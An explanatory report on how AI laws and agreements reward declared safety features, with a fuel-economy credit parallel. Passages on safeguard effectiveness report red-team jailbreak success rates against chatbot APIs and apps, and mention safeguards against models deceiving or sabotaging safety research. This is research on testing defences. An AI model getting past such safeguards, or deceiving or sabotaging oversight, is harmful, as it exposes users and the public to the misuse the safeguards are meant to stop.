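# Compliance credits for declared AI safety features that are not verified in use

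## What a compliance credit is and how it loses touch with results

A compliance credit is any regulatory advantage that a company receives for a feature or practice it has declared. The advantage can be points towards a standard, a legal defence, a smaller fine or lighter supervision. For example, American fuel-economy rules gave carmakers extra credit for cars that could run on ethanol, though most of those cars continued to burn petrol. AI law seldom uses points. Its credits are mostly legal defences, presumptions and lighter supervision, but companies still receive them on the basis of what they declare.

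Suppose a chatbot developer tells its regulator that it has a filter that blocks requests for help building weapons. The declaration gives the developer a legal presumption that it took reasonable care, which anyone who later sues has to disprove. The filter exists, but the developer runs it only in its own chat app. Most of the traffic goes through the service that other businesses use to build the same model into their products, and the developer leaves the filter off there. The developer keeps the whole presumption even though the filter covers only a small part of the requests.

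The case is invented, but developers do sell the same model through separate services with different protections. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) reports that other companies' software usually reaches the model through an API, a technical interface where the vendor's checks are most limited and often optional. The public usually reaches it through a website or app, where the vendor can add filters, hidden instructions and age checks. A declaration that "the model has a filter" doesn't specify which of these services has it.

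Regulators still have decent reasons for granting credits on declarations. A form takes little work to process, while testing a product takes engineers, access and a new round of work after every update. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that the pace of AI development makes it hard to test protections under realistic conditions. Credits also reward investment before anyone is harmed, which liability does only indirectly. Finally, the company knows far more about its product than the regulator does, so asking the company is the obvious way to find out, though a regulator that has to ask usually cannot check the answer.

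### What AI developers declare

Much of AI regulation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Developers declare this figure, and those whose figure falls below a legal threshold may avoid the duties that apply above it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can give a novice useful help with a dangerous virus. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Developers' safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use after release. Bengio and colleagues describe the common practice of layering safeguards so that one may catch what another misses.

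The stage at which a safety feature is added matters a good deal for credits. Refusal training changes the model itself, so every service built on that model inherits the change unless someone retrains the model. A filter is separate software that someone has to connect to each service and can later disconnect.

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. It typically names the evaluations to run, the capability levels that trigger extra protections, and the protections themselves. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because there are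 no standardised external audits.

### From declaration to result

Four links connect a declaration with a reduction in harm: the feature must be declared, present, in use and effective.

It can be hard to establish what a company has declared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of Magic, a developer of coding models. Magic promises to train models to refuse harmful requests, then adds that "we may implement techniques such as output safety classifiers" (automated filters). Because of the word "may", nobody could show that Magic had broken the second part. A dispute in February 2026 was also about wording. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report for a new coding model, OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as highly capable in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged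 that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that these were missing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

A feature is present when it exists in the product or the organisation, as installed software, say, or a written procedure. It is in use when it operates in the product or activity that people actually meet. It is effective to the extent that it reduces harm compared with what would have happened without it. If each of the last three links is expressed as a share, the benefit that a declaration really delivers is:

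realised benefit = declared benefit × share present × share in use × share effective

The declared benefit, which the credit assumes, is the reduction in harm if the feature runs everywhere and works as described. The share in use is a fraction of the places where the feature is present, and the share effective is a fraction of the places where it is in use, so the formula doesn't count any failure twice.

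Set the declared benefit of the weapons filter at 100 units. The developer has installed it in services that carry 95 per cent of the traffic, has switched it on for 10 per cent of that, and where it runs it achieves 60 per cent of the promised reduction in harm:

100 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 5.7

The developer receives credit for 100 units and delivers 5.7. These numbers are illustrative, but they show where attention should go. Installing the filter in the missing 5 per cent of services would raise the result only to 6.0. Making the filter perfect but leaving it mostly switched off would raise it to 9.5. Switching on the existing mediocre filter wherever it is installed would raise it to 57. An inspector who checks that the software is installed confirms only the 0.95, the one share that was already nearly complete.

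The formula's weakness is that it averages over requests. A person set on misuse can try several services and settle on an unprotected one, so a filter covering 10 per cent of the traffic does almost nothing to stop them. Even 95 per cent coverage may not help much if the remaining 5 per cent is easy to find. The average works better for careless or impulsive misuse.

The last share has a similar problem, because it depends on how many times an attacker tries. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Attempts are rarely independent, since attackers learn, but if they were, that would correspond to a success rate of roughly 7 per cent on any single try. A company could then honestly describe the same safeguard as 93 per cent effective on each attempt or 50 per cent effective over ten.

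Measuring the last share also requires a comparison with the feature absent, which outsiders can seldom arrange. The audit by Steel and colleagues came close. They ran 420 multi-turn attacks on four chatbot products, trying to elicit kinds of harmful content named in a Canadian bill, and tested both the API and the consumer app where they could. Attacks on Google's Gemini succeeded in 62 per cent of runs through the API and 67 per cent in the app, so the consumer layer added essentially no protection. For ChatGPT the rate fell from 62 per cent through the API to 38 per cent in the app, which looks like an effective share of about 0.39. But the app was mostly serving a different model from the one tested through the API, so they could not tell whether the added protections or the change of model caused the drop. Attacks on Meta AI's app succeeded in only 5 per cent of runs, which they credit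 to a classifier that blocks requests before the model can answer, but Meta AI had no public API to provide a baseline. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude succeeded in 2 per cent of runs through the API, which left almost nothing for a consumer layer to prevent.

Companies are better placed to make such comparisons, but few seem to. An OECD analysis cited by Bengio and colleagues covered 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme, and found that few systematically check whether the controls they document correspond to real-world outcomes. Academic research also tends to study practices more than outcomes. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn whether a team follows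 a procedure, but not whether the procedure prevents harm.

### False declarations, idle features and weak features

A low realised benefit can come about in three ways, which call for different remedies.

A false declaration describes something that does not exist or cannot do what the company says. For example, the blood-testing company Theranos claimed to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood. *Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024) lists falsified lab reports and staged demonstrations among the company's failures. Fraud law already covers this kind of conduct, but it can be enforced only if someone discovers the fraud.

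When a feature is idle, the declaration is true but the feature does not operate. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, studied a similar case outside technology. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and many formally adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Some then bought the shares, but others bought few or none. A board that authorises a buyback and buys nothing has made no false statement, and neither has the developer whose filter is switched off in most of its services.

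A weak feature is present and running but does little. Nestlé built a system to monitor and remedy child labour in its cocoa supply chain, and supported it with local training and real effort. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) reports that many years later the system had not substantially reduced child labour on the farms. An inspector would still have found the system in order. Gemini's consumer layer, as audited, appears to be a similar case in AI.

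None of this requires bad faith, except perhaps the outright lie. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that practice departed from policy in different ways and for different reasons, even among firms under identical pressure. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intended and sometimes unplanned. A filter can sit idle because an executive wanted faster responses, or because the team that launched a new service did not know it was supposed to connect one. The realised benefit is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, because a penalty for deceit does not address a team's ignorance of the requirement.

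### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists call the separation of an organisation's formal commitments from its actual work "decoupling". The idea goes back to a 1977 paper by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued that organisations adopt respectable-looking structures partly to gain legitimacy, and then shield their daily work from them. For a long time researchers looked mainly for policies that organisations adopted but did not carry out, as with the idle filter. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) called this policy–practice decoupling and argued that the focus on it hid a more prevalent and more consequential gap. In that second kind, means–ends decoupling, an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the practice does not serve its purpose, as with the weak filter.

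A company can show both gaps at once. *Decoupling Among CSR Policies, Programs, and Impacts*, a study of about 1,000 large companies, distinguishes social responsibility policies, the programmes that implement them and the resulting impacts, any of which can diverge from the others. It uses the term "purely ceremonial" only for full divergence among all three.

Means–ends decoupling is easy to miss because the people involved are visibly busy. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study of one company's work on the EU's AI Act, shows how it can start. Where developers saw no connection between a requirement and the quality of their system, they rated its benefit beyond compliance as "negligible", and the study warns that documentation can then satisfy the formal criteria without real engagement. The study also describes a case that the formula leaves out. To comply with the duty to tell people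 that they are dealing with an AI, the teams only wrote down what they already did. The feature may well be effective in such a case, but a credit for it would reward something the company was already doing.

Monitoring can show an outsider with access whether a filter is running. It helps much less with the means–ends gap, because whether the filter prevents harm is a question about cause and effect, and the answer may vary from place to place. Athanasopoulou and colleagues compared four multinationals, using 81 interviews, and found that the two with the smaller means–ends gap kept finding out what was happening at particular sites and adapted their practices to suit. The other two concentrated on making practice uniform across the company. The sample is small, and the researchers judged success largely from what managers and beneficiaries said. Still, the finding is uncomfortable for regulators,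 because uniform practice is easiest for outsiders to inspect.

*Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) describes a general trade-off of this kind. Where outsiders have trouble seeing what companies do and what comes of it, rule-makers use concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives to get companies to at least comply. Those rules leave companies little room to adapt, so closing the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between means and ends. The argument is theoretical, illustrated with voluntary environmental and social standards, and does not settle how large the effect is. By the formula, if a strict rule doubled the filter's share in use from 0.10 to 0.20, the public would still gain as long as the share effective, initially 0.60, stayed above 0.30. A rule that gets a mostly idle feature running can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes the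 feature considerably less effective. Once the feature runs nearly everywhere, use can't rise much further, and even a small loss of effectiveness can outweigh the gain.

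## What AI laws and government agreements give in return for declarations

In the invented filter case, a developer gained a presumption of reasonable care by declaring a safeguard. None of the main American or European AI laws offers exactly this exchange. Texas presumes that every company used reasonable care, without asking for a declaration, and adds a defence that depends partly on following a recognised risk framework. The EU gives softer advantages to companies that sign a code of practice. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but offer no legal advantage in return.

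That last arrangement simply requires a company to keep its word. A credit puts a company in a better legal position than a competitor that declared nothing, whereas this duty adds a liability, because the state can penalise the company for departing from its framework once the framework is public. Credits therefore encourage companies to declare a great deal, while the threat of penalties encourages them to promise little, or to promise it vaguely, as Magic did with the word "may".

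The instruments are easiest to compare by what the company declares, what it gains, who checks, and how it can lose that benefit.

### Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI systems for certain purposes, such as inciting people to harm themselves or discriminating unlawfully against a protected group. The state attorney general enforces it, and private citizens cannot sue under it.

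Under the act, "There is a rebuttable presumption that a person used reasonable care", which the attorney general can disprove. A company gets this presumption without declaring anything, even if it has never written a safety policy, so it gives nobody a reason to adopt a safeguard or claim to have one. The presumption may also make little difference in practice, because the main prohibitions depend on intent, which the attorney general has to prove anyway, and nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft that did require it.

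The defence matters more. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through someone's feedback, through testing (including red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave), or while following a state agency's guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the company "substantially complies" with a recognised risk-management framework. The act names one, the Generative AI Profile that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework.

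Under this wording, complying with the NIST framework only makes a company's internal review count as a valid way of discovering a violation. Compliance is not a defence by itself, and a company that finds the same violation by red-teaming doesn't need the framework.

The text requires no specific evidence of use. It doesn't define substantial compliance, list the records a company must keep or require an outside assessor. The NIST profile doesn't settle this either, because it is a voluntary guide with roughly 200 suggested actions, and organisations choose those that suit them. Two companies could both claim substantial compliance while having few practices in common. The verb "complies" refers to conduct, so a court could well refuse the defence to a company that adopted the framework on paper and never ran the procedures, but the legislature left judges to decide what proof to require.

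The act also doesn't require the company to fix what it discovers. Read literally, the defence protects a company that finds a violation in an internal review and doesn't fix it. A court might reject that reading, and the attorney general could argue that a company that knowingly continues a violation has committed a new one.

Another provision rewards a declaration more directly. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time, makes any changes to its internal policies needed to prevent a repeat, and sends a written statement that it has cured the violation, with documents showing how. Most of the evidence of the cure comes from the company.

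A company that breaches its statement faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000, the same range as for a curable violation that it never claimed to have fixed, so the act adds no penalty for the false assurance. Other penalties can be higher: $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured, and $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues. The daily penalty could make a false claim of cure expensive if the attorney general discovers it.

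Finding out may be difficult. After a consumer complains through the attorney general's website, the attorney general can investigate and demand the company's performance metrics, the system's known limitations and a "high-level description" of its safeguards and its monitoring after release. The company supplies all of this information. The attorney general can also demand other reasonably necessary documents, which might include logs showing whether a filter was running, but the act gives no express power to test the system.

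Two other protections don't depend on safeguards. A developer is not liable when another person uses its system in a forbidden way, so the developer in the filter case might not need a defence in Texas. A federally insured bank that complies with all banking laws automatically counts as complying with the ban on discrimination. This second protection is a true credit, although bank supervisors check some of the compliance it depends on.

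### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, had a similar defence with tighter conditions. It required developers and deployers (the businesses that put a system to use) to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring and lending. A company that met the act's specific duties gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. For deployers, those duties included running a risk-management programme and assessing the system's impact, so a statement alone was not enough.

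The act also contained an affirmative defence, a ground for escaping liability that the act expressly required the company to prove. The company had to have discovered the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and then cured it. It also had to be following the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. Texas's defence does not require a cure, and it requires a framework only if the company discovered the violation through internal review.

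Even Colorado's version did not specify what would prove that a company was following a framework. The attorney general could ask deployers for their risk-management policies and impact assessments, which would show that the procedures existed and perhaps that staff had carried them out. But a company could succeed with the defence without showing whether the procedures reduced discrimination.

Colorado postponed the act and then rewrote it in 2026. The rewrite dropped the general duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, along with the presumption and the framework defence. The remaining duties are mainly to notify people about automated decisions and explain them. Losing the presumption and the defence made little difference to companies, because the rewrite also removed the liability these protected them from.

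### The EU AI Act

In the EU, a company earns compliance credit by signing the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code adds detail to two articles of the AI Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy, among other things. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A provider that signs the Code's safety chapter commits to writing and implementing a safety framework, and to sending the framework and a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models.

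In return, Articles 53 and 55 allow the provider to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised European standards exist. A provider that does not sign the Code has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Relying on the Code gives a provider less than the presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for companies that follow the harmonised standards. The Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

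Signing also brings lighter supervision. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, while companies outside it could expect more requests for information. For the first year, the Commission would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, not as having broken the Code. A company could therefore get credit that year for a commitment before carrying it out. There was a practical case for this leniency, since the Code was new and companies needed time to set up the procedures. It was also temporary, and the Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August 2026.

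Signing a code of practice can also affect fines. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and requires the Commission to take into account commitments "made" in codes of practice when it sets the amount. Because "made" does not specify whether the commitments were kept, a provider could argue that it deserves a reduction for signing even if it later fell short. The Commission could reply that a company that promised a safeguard and left it idle deserves a larger fine than one that promised nothing. The article allows both arguments, although the Commission's guidelines treat commitments as a possible mitigating factor. A sensible reading would give weight only to commitments the company kept, but the Commission has yet to settle the point in a fining decision.

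The EU's checks go further than those in Texas. The Commission can demand documents, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or the source code. It can fine a provider for refusing access or supplying misleading information. The Code's safety chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that can't find a qualified evaluator. But the Commission can choose whether to use its powers, and the Act doesn't require it to test every signatory's model before the signatory benefits from signing.

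A company can also give up part of the credit by declining to sign a chapter of the Code, in which case it cannot rely on the Code for the duties in that chapter. xAI, for example, signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and a model above a compute threshold. They must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer assesses dangerous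 capabilities, when it applies safeguards and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

None of this earns the developer a presumption or a defence. If it fails to follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers, though a long-running failure might involve more than one violation.

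SB 53 can apply to a developer that leaves a safety feature off if its framework says precisely enough where the feature runs, but the law is much harder to apply to a feature that runs and works poorly. Suppose the framework says that the developer's weapons filter runs on every service. Leaving the filter off for other businesses' traffic would then violate SB 53. If the framework says only that the developer "uses filters", the same conduct may be lawful. If the filter runs everywhere but stops very little, the developer has kept its word, and the state has a case only if the developer also misled people about how well the filter worked.

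*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic of SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law has been weaker on verification. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. Employee reports may be the most likely way for people to discover that a safeguard isn't in use. The law doesn't require audits, because legislators removed a provision for annual audits from 2030 before passing the bill. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

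One part of SB 53 does let a declaration change a company's duties. If the state designates a federal incident-reporting rule as adequate, a developer can declare that it will follow that rule instead of California's. Breaking the federal rule then counts as a violation of California law. This is a better design than the Texas defence because the declaration replaces one enforceable duty with another and doesn't reduce the developer's legal exposure.

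Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers. These developers will have to publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. For missing reports and false statements, the state can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, publishing a framework does not protect developers from liability.

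Illinois's law, SB 315, which also applies from the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require this. An annual audit gives someone outside the company a regular occasion to compare the framework with what staff do, whereas California and New York depend more on incidents, reports and whistleblowers to prompt an investigation. The benefit will depend on how much access the auditors have and whether they report accurately.

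All three laws give developers considerable freedom over how demanding their frameworks are. That suits a fast-changing technology, but it also means that a cautious lawyer will advise a developer to commit to less. The laws partly limit this by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects. A developer therefore can't leave out the hard topics, but it can word its commitments on them so that they are difficult to break.

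### California's independent verification organisations

California also considered a true credit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records the bill's successive versions, shows that in 2025 the bill offered developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. To qualify, a developer needed a certificate for the model or application that was valid at the time of the injury. The certificate would have come from a private body that the attorney general designated for renewable three-year terms.

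This credit had a stronger safeguard than the one in the filter case, because the company needed a certifier's approval as well as its own declaration. Each certifier had to present a plan for keeping risks from certified models acceptably low, and had to withdraw certificates from models that stopped meeting its requirements. A developer could lose the presumption if its certificate was withdrawn, and an injured person could rebut it in court. But the presumption depended on whether the certificate was valid, not on what was happening in the service where the injury occurred. If the certificate covered only the underlying model, it might not have shown whether a business customer's product was running the filter.

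The argument for such a presumption is that few developers will volunteer for outside assessment without a reward, because it is expensive and exposes a company to bad news. The argument against is that it would disadvantage injured people, who would have to disprove a company's care using evidence that the company mostly holds. Which side is right depends largely on whether certifiers reliably distinguish safe products from dangerous ones. If they do, the presumption will usually protect companies that deserve it, but otherwise it will protect careless companies too.

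SB 813 as enacted seems not to include the credit. The official summaries omit the presumption after legislators replaced the certifying bodies with "independent verification organisations", and the summary of the enacted version lists no protection from liability. The bill became law on 9 September 2026 as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate the organisations, which must show expertise in assessing AI risks and report annually to the agency and the legislature. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January.

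The legislature also dropped a more ambitious structure. In an intermediate version analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a new state commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors to apply. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced standards would have identified systems that substantially exceeded it. These tiers could have supported a graded credit, with more protection for companies that showed more. The enacted version gives the work to an existing agency instead of a commission.

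Intermediate versions of SB 813 also depended on the enactment of a companion bill, AB 1405, which provides for a public register of AI auditors. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 required auditors to enrol before auditing AI systems and created a way to report their misconduct. The final summary of SB 813 omits this condition, so the verification organisations can go ahead without the register. Such a register covers who may audit and gives audited companies no legal advantage.

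California will therefore have state-approved verifiers but no legal reward for using them. A developer could still show a favourable assessment to customers, or offer it to a court as ordinary evidence of care. That may be enough to persuade developers who expect to do well, but those who expect a poor result, whose declarations most need checking, have little reason to ask for an assessment.

### The White House Joint Commitment

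On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that its four points cover internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, enough authority for the staff who oversee them, outside assessments, and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it.

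The companies added deadlines in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company can meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor has examined anything.

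Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that outside assessors are supposed to establish whether a company's controls work, not only whether the company has followed its own document. But the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, and one could hire a firm that helped design its controls. Desai heads a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter professional requirements, but the accord does leave these gaps.

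The companies' gain is less clear. The commitment gives them no defence, presumption or reduced fine. Its value may be political and shared among them, because it serves as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Duball reports Trump continues to oppose. If voluntary promises help to hold off binding rules, every developer benefits, including any that breaks its promises, and the government can't withdraw that benefit from a single company.

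A company that breaks a pledge could still face legal consequences if it misled its customers about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business statements. But Duball notes that Trump did not include the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models.

### The instruments compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

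| Instrument and status | What the company declares | What it gains | Who checks | How it loses the gain, or what a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas TRAIGA: presumption (in force) | Nothing | Presumption of reasonable care | Attorney general | Attorney general disproves it |
| Texas TRAIGA: defence and cure (in force) | That it follows a risk framework, or has cured a violation | Escape from liability if internal review finds the violation; no lawsuit after a cure | Attorney general, mainly from company documents | Court finds no substantial compliance or no real cure; $10,000–$12,000 for breaching a cure statement |
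| Colorado's 2024 act (rewritten in 2026) | That it met its duties, or followed a framework and cured the violation | Presumption of care; affirmative defence | Attorney general | The rewrite removed both credits |
| EU Code of Practice (fines possible since August 2026) | Signature, safety framework and model reports | A route to showing compliance, lighter supervision, possibly a smaller fine | Commission, which can test models | Opting out of a chapter, or failing to comply; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
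| California SB 53 (in force) | Framework, model reports, risk summaries | No credit | Attorney general; no required audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework and incident reports | No credit | State authorities | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Framework | No credit | Independent auditors every year from 2028 | State enforcement |
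| California SB 813, 2025 version (not enacted) | Evidence for a private certifier | Presumption of care in injury lawsuits | Certifier designated by the attorney general | Loss of the certificate, or rebuttal in court |
| California SB 813, enacted version (from January 2027) | Whatever it submits for voluntary assessment | No liability protection in the official summary | Independent verification organisations | No legal credit to lose |
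| White House Joint Commitment (voluntary) | Controls, safety team, auditor, board review | No legal credit; perhaps less pressure for legislation | Auditors whom the company hires | No stated penalty |

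## Credits for cars that could use cleaner fuel but seldom did

AI credits are too new to have much of a record, but the American credit for flexible-fuel vehicles ran from model years 1993 to 2019, long enough to compare what carmakers installed with the fuel drivers used. Carmakers earned the full credit for building cars that could run on the cleaner fuel, whether or not anyone used it, much like the developer whose weapons filter is switched off in most of its services.

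A flexible-fuel vehicle can run on ordinary petrol or on E85, a blend of petrol with up to 85 per cent ethanol. It differs little from an ordinary car, and a driver who never buys E85 may never notice the difference. A sensor detects the fuel, the engine software adjusts, and larger injectors make up for ethanol's lower energy content.

Congress created the credit in the Alternative Motor Fuels Act of 1988 to end a standoff. Carmakers said they would build vehicles for other fuels if drivers could buy the fuel, and fuel companies said they would install the pumps if there were vehicles to fill. Congress decided to start with the carmakers. Under the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) rules, each maker's new cars and light trucks had to reach a set average number of miles per gallon (mpg). A maker that fell short owed $5.50 per vehicle for every 0.1 mpg of the shortfall. The 1988 act let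 makers raise their official average by building vehicles that could use ethanol, methanol or natural gas.

### How a 25 mpg car counted as a 40 mpg car

Congress assumed that owners would drive half their miles on the alternative fuel. It also divided the car's mileage on E85 by 0.15, because only 15 per cent of the blend is petrol. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Effects of the Alternative Motor Fuels Act CAFE Incentives Policy* (2002), a report to Congress written with the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of a car that does 25 mpg on petrol and 15 mpg on alcohol fuel:

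15 / 0.15 = 100 mpg

1 / (0.5/25 + 0.5/100) = 40 mpg

The seemingly absurd result is correct for the driver Congress had in mind, who drives half the distance on each fuel. Over 100 miles, the car burns 4 gallons on petrol or about 6.7 gallons on E85, which contain 1 gallon of petrol. That driver therefore uses 2.5 gallons of petrol per 100 miles, or one gallon every 40 miles.

If the driver uses E85 for 1 per cent of the distance, the car burns 3.97 gallons of petrol per 100 miles, or about 25.2 mpg. The carmaker gets credit for saving 1.5 gallons, but the driver saves 0.03, or 2 per cent of that. The car has the feature and it works as the maker says, so nearly all of the gap between the credited and actual savings comes from how little the driver uses E85.

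The other 98 per cent still counted towards compliance. Because CAFE sets an average, a maker could use the credited 1.5 gallons to offset another vehicle that burned 1.5 gallons more per 100 miles than the standard would otherwise have allowed. A maker that did so would raise total petrol consumption with almost every flexible-fuel vehicle it sold.

Until model year 2004, Congress let the credit add at most 1.2 mpg to the average of each of a maker's fleets. The Department of Transportation then extended the credit for four years with a cap of 0.9 mpg, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *New Administration Policy Increases Oil Dependence And Global Warming*. Public Citizen, which had sued over the extension with two other groups, dropped the case after Congress wrote the credit back into law with a cap of 1.2 mpg. A 2007 energy law kept that cap through model year 2014 and then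 lowered it by 0.2 mpg a year, to zero in model year 2020.

### What drivers actually burned

The credit led carmakers to build flexible-fuel vehicles. They built no flexible-fuel light trucks in model year 1997, but by 2000 nearly 8 per cent of new light trucks were flexible-fuel. About 1.2 million flexible-fuel vehicles were on the road by the time of the 2002 report.

The United States had 176,000 petrol stations but only 121 places that sold E85, mostly in the Midwest. In April 2000, the amount of E85 with the same energy as a gallon of petrol cost $1.80, while the petrol cost $1.52. Many owners also did not know that their vehicles could use E85. In 2000, Americans used E85 equivalent to 3.3 million gallons of petrol, or less than three gallons for each vehicle that could run on it.

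The U.S. Department of Transportation and its partners estimated the credit's effect on petroleum use by comparing two cases. In the first, there was no credit, and makers met the standard by improving their vehicles. In the second, makers used the credit to relax the standard for the rest of their fleets, and flexible-fuel vehicles took 1 per cent of their fuel as E85, slightly more than the real share. Petroleum use from 1996 to 2000 was 772 million gallons higher in the second case. The report describes this as about 1 per cent of highway petroleum use, which appears to be an error. Its own totals put highway use at around 155 billion gallons a year, so the increase was about 0.1 per cent over the five years.

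The agencies called their estimate an upper bound because they could not know what makers would have done without the credit. A maker might have built the same vehicles and paid the penalties. Several European luxury brands routinely paid them, but the big American companies, which earned almost all of the credits, had historically met the standards. The Center for Auto Safety quotes a Ford vice-president describing the view that the law "does not allow the payment of penalties" as an alternative to restricting products. If American makers held that view, the true figure is probably closer to the upper bound than to zero.

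The agencies also projected the credit's effects to 2008. If E85 use stayed at 1 per cent, they expected the credit to increase petroleum consumption by 14 billion gallons under the 0.9 mpg cap and 17 billion under the 1.2 mpg cap. At 50 per cent, petroleum consumption hardly changed, as the arithmetic above predicts. Projected greenhouse gas emissions rose even when the agencies assumed owners used only E85, because making and burning corn ethanol still released about three quarters as much greenhouse gas as petrol. The feature would therefore have been too weak to make the credit good for the climate, even if owners had always used it.

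### What the credit was worth to carmakers

In model year 1999, DaimlerChrysler's light trucks averaged 20.74 mpg with the credit and 19.80 mpg without it, according to mid-year figures in the report to Congress. The standard was 20.7 mpg. Without the credit or a surplus from other years, the company would have owed $49.50 for every light truck it sold.

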